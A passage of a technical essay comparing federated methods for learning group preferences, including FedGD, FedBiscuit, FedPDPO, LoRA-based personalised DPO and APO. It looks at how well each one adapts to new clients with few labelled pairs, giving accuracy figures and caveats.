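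The quotient, averaged over clients and layers, was 0.10 for the federated model, 0.86 for the separate group models and 1.14 for the pooled model. The difference is related to how confident the models are. For a pair with reward gap m in favour of the chosen reply, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is 1 − sigmoid(m). This is about 0.08 at m = 2.4 but about one ten-millionth at m = 16, so a confident model gets almost no gradient from pairs it already ranks correctly. Because the quotient divides by the original gradient, components close to zero can inflate it, and a confident model may have a high quotient partly because of this division.

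Headroom measures whether a step goes in the right direction for one particular pair that the client did not train on. It is

H = −η ⟨∇m(θ), g(θ)⟩,

where ∇m shows how each parameter affects the pair's reward gap and the angle brackets denote the dot product. H estimates how much one step on the client's training data will raise the gap. With two parameters, ∇m = (1, 2), g = (−3, −1) and η = 0.1, the Headroom is 0.5, so a gap of −2.3 would become about −1.8.

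Headroom was positive on 96% of the test pairs that the federated model initially got wrong, and ten steps of fine-tuning corrected 92% of them. For the separate group models, Headroom was positive on 60% of errors, and fine-tuning corrected 26%. Fine-tuning also did little harm to the federated model's correct predictions, 94% of which stayed correct.

A new group could compute both measures from its own labelled pairs before deciding whether to fine-tune. It would need both, because a starting point can have large positive Headroom and still be useless after ten steps.

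### Unequal groups

One run had two groups of fifteen clients and two groups of five, and both larger groups wanted elementary language. After 200 rounds of plain federated averaging, ten steps of fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged at 61.8%.

Headroom was positive on 97% of the errors, but fine-tuning corrected only 2% of them. The average reward gap on these pairs was −27.0, so the model gave the client's actual choice a probability of about two in a trillion. With equal groups, the gap was −2.3, a probability of about 9%. If ten fine-tuning steps raise the gap by 5, they correct a prediction that starts at −2.3, but one that starts at −27.0 only rises to −22.0 and stays wrong.

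Group size doesn't fully explain why the model had become so one-sided, because the model also favoured humorous replies even though twenty clients wanted humour and twenty didn't. It was right about 98% of the time for the large group that wanted elementary, humorous replies and about 10% of the time for the small group that wanted neither. The overall average was 61.8%, so the other large group, which wanted elementary but serious replies, can't have started above roughly 63%.

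Random sampling may be another cause. Each round uses only five of the 40 clients, so even sides of equal size are unevenly represented in most rounds, and a group of five clients is missing from 49% of them. Kim and colleagues changed only the sampling, drawing one client from each group and a fifth client from any group. Accuracy then started lower, at 54.95%, but rose to 92.35% after ten steps, and every group passed 90%.

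This remedy requires the groups to be identified on the server. Kim and colleagues' proposed method, FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), uses the first half of the training rounds to find them.

1. The server creates several expert models and a reference model, and assigns the clients to the experts at random.
2. In each round, it samples clients so that every current group has an equal chance of being represented. Each sampled client trains its group's expert for 30 steps and returns it.
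3. The server updates each expert with a running average of the copies returned since the last reassignment. It sets the reference model to the plain average of all copies from the current round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each client computes the loss of every expert on 50 validation pairs and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server resets all experts to the reference model, so that they don't carry over what they learned from former members.
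5. Halfway through training, the clients choose an expert one last time. The server keeps the resulting groups and discards the experts.
6. In the remaining rounds, the server trains a single new model with balanced sampling. It averages the copies within each group first and then gives every group the same weight.

A newcomer to FedGD doesn't have to work out which group it belongs to, because there is only one model to download. FedBiscuit, by contrast, keeps a model for each cluster and forces the clusters to be equally large.

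With four experts, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. It still worked with two, although it then separated the clients only by language level; accuracy after ten steps with unequal groups was 91.0%. Starting the final model afresh was more important when the groups were equal. When the server continued from the reference model instead, accuracy after ten steps fell from 94.55% to 87.95%, probably because the reference model had learned from rounds in which many clients were in the wrong group.

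Longer training removes most of FedGD's advantage. After 400 rounds with unequal groups, plain federated averaging started at 55.60% and reached 90.55% in ten fine-tuning steps. After 80 steps it was at 93.80%, compared with 93.75% for FedGD. FedGD therefore mainly saves fine-tuning steps, which helps if clients are phones. A survey institute that fine-tunes a small model once can easily run 80 steps if it has enough labelled pairs.

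Starting from a separate model for each discovered cluster did worse than either. Clients that started from FedBiscuit's models reached 71% after 80 steps with equal groups and 81% with unequal ones. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, had already reported that starting from one shared model gives better personalised models than starting from several, as long as clients can fine-tune for long enough.

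### Thirty-four human annotators

The effect was much smaller on real preferences. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 34 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts, again using a language model with half a billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Starting point | Before fine-tuning | After 80 steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model, no shared training | 51.24 | 52.12 | 54.59 |
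| One model trained on pooled data | 58.06 | 57.06 | 61.00 |
| FedBiscuit | 59.12 | 58.53 | 57.06 |
| Plain federated averaging | 60.82 | 61.53 | 63.00 |
| FedGD | 60.59 | 61.71 | 64.41 |

FedGD gained 3.8 points in 240 steps, compared with 45 points in ten steps in the simulation with equal groups. It led plain federated averaging by 1.4 points, or 24 of the 1,700 test pairs (50 per annotator). This lead may be due to chance, because sampling error alone is about 1.2 points for each method and all results come from a single random seed.

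Accuracy also varied between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for plain federated averaging. But with 50 test pairs per annotator, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6.8 points even if FedGD predicted all annotators equally well, so we can't tell from these data whether some people benefited more than others.

A shared model can start at 50% because its clients' opposing decisions cancel out in averaging. This one started at 60%, and its annotators had met to reach a consensus, so there were probably few opposing decisions to cancel, and fine-tuning had little to add to what the shared model already predicted.

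Kim and colleagues also tried two larger language models on the same annotators. With Qwen-1.5B, FedGD rose from 68.65% to 70.29% in 240 steps, while plain federated averaging rose from 67.88% to 68.53%. With Gemma-2B, FedGD rose from 70.29% to 72.35%, and plain federated averaging from 71.29% to 71.47%. FedGD finished ahead by 30 test pairs with Qwen and 15 with Gemma. It finished ahead with all three models, which is mildly encouraging, though the three comparisons share the same annotators.

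The choice of language model mattered more than fine-tuning. Replacing the smallest model with Gemma-2B raised FedGD's final accuracy by 7.9 points, whereas fine-tuning Gemma-2B added 2.1. The unadapted federated Gemma model was within about a point of the best result. Annotators who fine-tuned Gemma on their own, without any shared training, averaged 67.71%, so starting from the shared model added about 4.6 points.

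### From training clients to newcomers

None of the FedGD experiments, including those in the appendix, holds out a client. The test pairs were new, but the clients had helped train the model they later fine-tuned. In 400 rounds with random sampling, each of the 40 simulated clients takes part about 50 times, training for 30 steps each time. Each client therefore trains for about 1,500 steps, or about 20 passes over its own 1,200 training pairs, before the ten steps of fine-tuning begin.

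A new client with one of the four familiar preferences would probably do almost as well. If the explanation in terms of detection and decision is right, the shared model has already learned from the training clients to detect humour and language level, and the new client needs the same ability.

An unseen group is harder to adapt to, because it is like an extremely small group. An experimenter could test this by removing all clients who want serious, PhD-level replies and sampling the other three groups equally. The shared model would lean towards elementary, humorous replies, the opposite of what the missing group wants, because two of the three remaining groups want elementary language and two want humour. Balancing the known groups wouldn't correct this, since the missing group has no clients to sample. If the lean is as strong as it was with groups of five, ten steps won't be enough.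 The experiment needs no new data and would test adaptation to an unseen group much more directly than the published results do.

The published results also give the amount of fine-tuning in steps rather than labels. The batch size in training was 16. If fine-tuning used the same size, ten steps would process 160 labelled pairs, 80 steps 1,280, and 240 steps 3,840. The simulated clients had 1,200 training pairs each, so ten steps would use each pair at most once. The annotators also had many judgements each, about 4,250 on average if the 34 of them made all 144,502 in the dataset.

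The Russian institute may have far fewer preference pairs. With 200 pairs, 240 steps would mean 19 passes over the same data, and the predictor could memorise the labels instead of learning what Russians prefer. With 20 pairs, even ten steps would mean eight passes. This might do no harm in the simulation, where one pair per style dimension is enough in principle to reveal a client's preferences, but real preferences are noisier. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues) treats personalisation from a few annotations per user as a separate problem, and FedGD's results provide little evidence about it.

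Stopping early is the usual protection against overfitting, but it is difficult with so little data. The institute could set aside 50 pairs and stop when accuracy on them no longer improves. But at accuracies near 60%, an estimate from 50 pairs has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to detect a four-point gain reliably. It may be safer to fix the number of steps in advance, based on a trial in which the consortium gives held-out training clients the same small number of pairs.

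### Keeping part of the model local

Another way to limit overfitting is to share most of the model and let each client train only a small part. Two recent methods divide the model in opposite ways. Both use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO derives the reward gap from how much training has changed the probability of each response:

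Δ = log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, Δ is 1.39. The loss is −log sigmoid(βΔ), where β is a scaling factor.

In *FedPDPO*, Zhu and colleagues freeze the original language model and share a LoRA adapter. Each client keeps three components private: the output layer that turns internal vectors into word probabilities, a reward head that scores each response, and a small adapter that sits in front of both. Training adds the scaled difference between the two responses' scores to Δ. In each round, clients first train their private components with the shared adapter frozen, then freeze those components and train the shared adapter.

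With ten clients holding film reviews, FedPDPO reached 85.23% accuracy, compared with 80.43% for the best baseline and 76.45% for plain federated DPO. Without the reward head, its accuracy fell to 81.94%. Depending on the experiment, the clients differed in the quality gap between their paired responses, in programming language, or in subject. Clients can differ in these ways without having opposite tastes, so the results are better evidence of how FedPDPO handles varied data than of how it handles conflicting preferences.

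A newcomer would download the shared adapter and train its own output layer, reward head and private adapter. In DistilGPT2, the small model used here, the output layer alone has about 39 million parameters if it has its usual size. With a few dozen preference pairs, the number of private parameters would be a serious concern. The newcomer can start the output layer from the original language model, but the reward head and private adapter have to start without help from other clients, whose versions never leave their machines. The main experiments don't test this step, because every client trains in every round.

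In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), clients share the whole base model and each keeps a LoRA adapter private, so a newcomer has much less to train. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. However, the method requires more communication because clients have to upload the base model's parameters in every round.

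The theory concerns gradient diversity, the average squared distance between each client's gradient and the gradient averaged over all clients. If the private adapters learn what is specific to each client, the updates to the shared model conflict less. Adapters that are still learning distort those updates, so a larger adapter isn't always better. In the experiments, measured diversity fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200, partly because of ordinary training progress.

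The experiments are small, with five clients and 120 pairs each. Average accuracy reached about 80%, but Jiang and Sarkar measured it on the clients' training pairs, so it doesn't show whether the adapters generalise, even for the clients that trained them. The main experiments include no new clients. A new client's adapter would have no effect at first, so the client would start with the base model alone. Training optimised that model in combination with the five existing adapters, and nobody has shown that it is a good starting point on its own.

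### Newcomers with twenty examples

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (October 2026) tests its method, APO (Approximate Pareto Optimality), on clients excluded from training. APO adapts an aligner instead of a preference predictor. The aligner is a language model that revises an existing answer to suit a client's stated priorities, such as a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

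APO first groups clients with compatible updates into clusters and trains a starting model for each cluster over 200 federated rounds. It then runs ten rounds of meta-training. In each round, clients take three training steps on a small set of examples, and the server moves the starting model towards the resulting models. This method has the same goal as MAML but does not differentiate through the clients' steps.

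One experiment used chatbot conversations with 131 training clients, and the other used UltraFeedback data with 95 training clients. For each cluster, the experimenters tested ten new clients on the chatbot data and five on UltraFeedback. Training used neither the new clients' examples nor their priorities. Each new client adapted the model with 20 examples. A separate reward model then scored the answers on 50 other examples, and the experimenters weighted the scores by the client's priorities. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

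| Data and language model | Federated start without meta-training | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Both starting models went through the same first phase, and newcomers adapted them with the same examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of meta-training. But the table probably overstates that effect, because the cluster scores behind the 0.79 match those labeled "best" in another of the paper's comparisons, where the corresponding average is 0.72. When the experimenters compared the two starting models at several points in training, meta-training with Llama had an average advantage of 1.8 points on UltraFeedback and 3.3 points on chatbot conversations. The advantage was positive in 52 of 56 comparisons.

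The paper also bounds how far a new client will be from the best result it could reach with plenty of data. Leaving out some constants, the expected gap after K steps is at most

(1 − c)^K · Δ₀ + C · σ²/S,

where Δ₀ is the gap at the start, c is the speed of learning, σ² is the noise in the gradient and S is the number of examples per step. With c = 0.2 and three steps, about half of the initial gap remains, so a better start helps directly. More steps shrink only the first term. The noise term falls only with more examples per step or a smaller step size, which also slows learning.

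The proof assumes fresh examples at every step. Three steps with batches of eight, as in meta-training, require 24 examples, so a new group with 20 has to reuse some. The starting gap in the bound is also small only if the new group's priorities are close to those of its cluster.

These newcomers' exact priorities were new to the model, but the qualities they weighed had appeared in training. The qualities were helpfulness and safety in one dataset, and helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in the other. The newcomers also stated their priorities as numbers in the prompt, so the model didn't have to infer them from choices. The Russian institute can't describe its compatriots' views on democracy and the economy as a weighting of helpfulness and safety. A test closer to the institute's case would leave one quality out of training, adapt the model to newcomers who care about that quality using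 20 labelled pairs and no stated weights, and measure how often the adapted model predicts their other choices.
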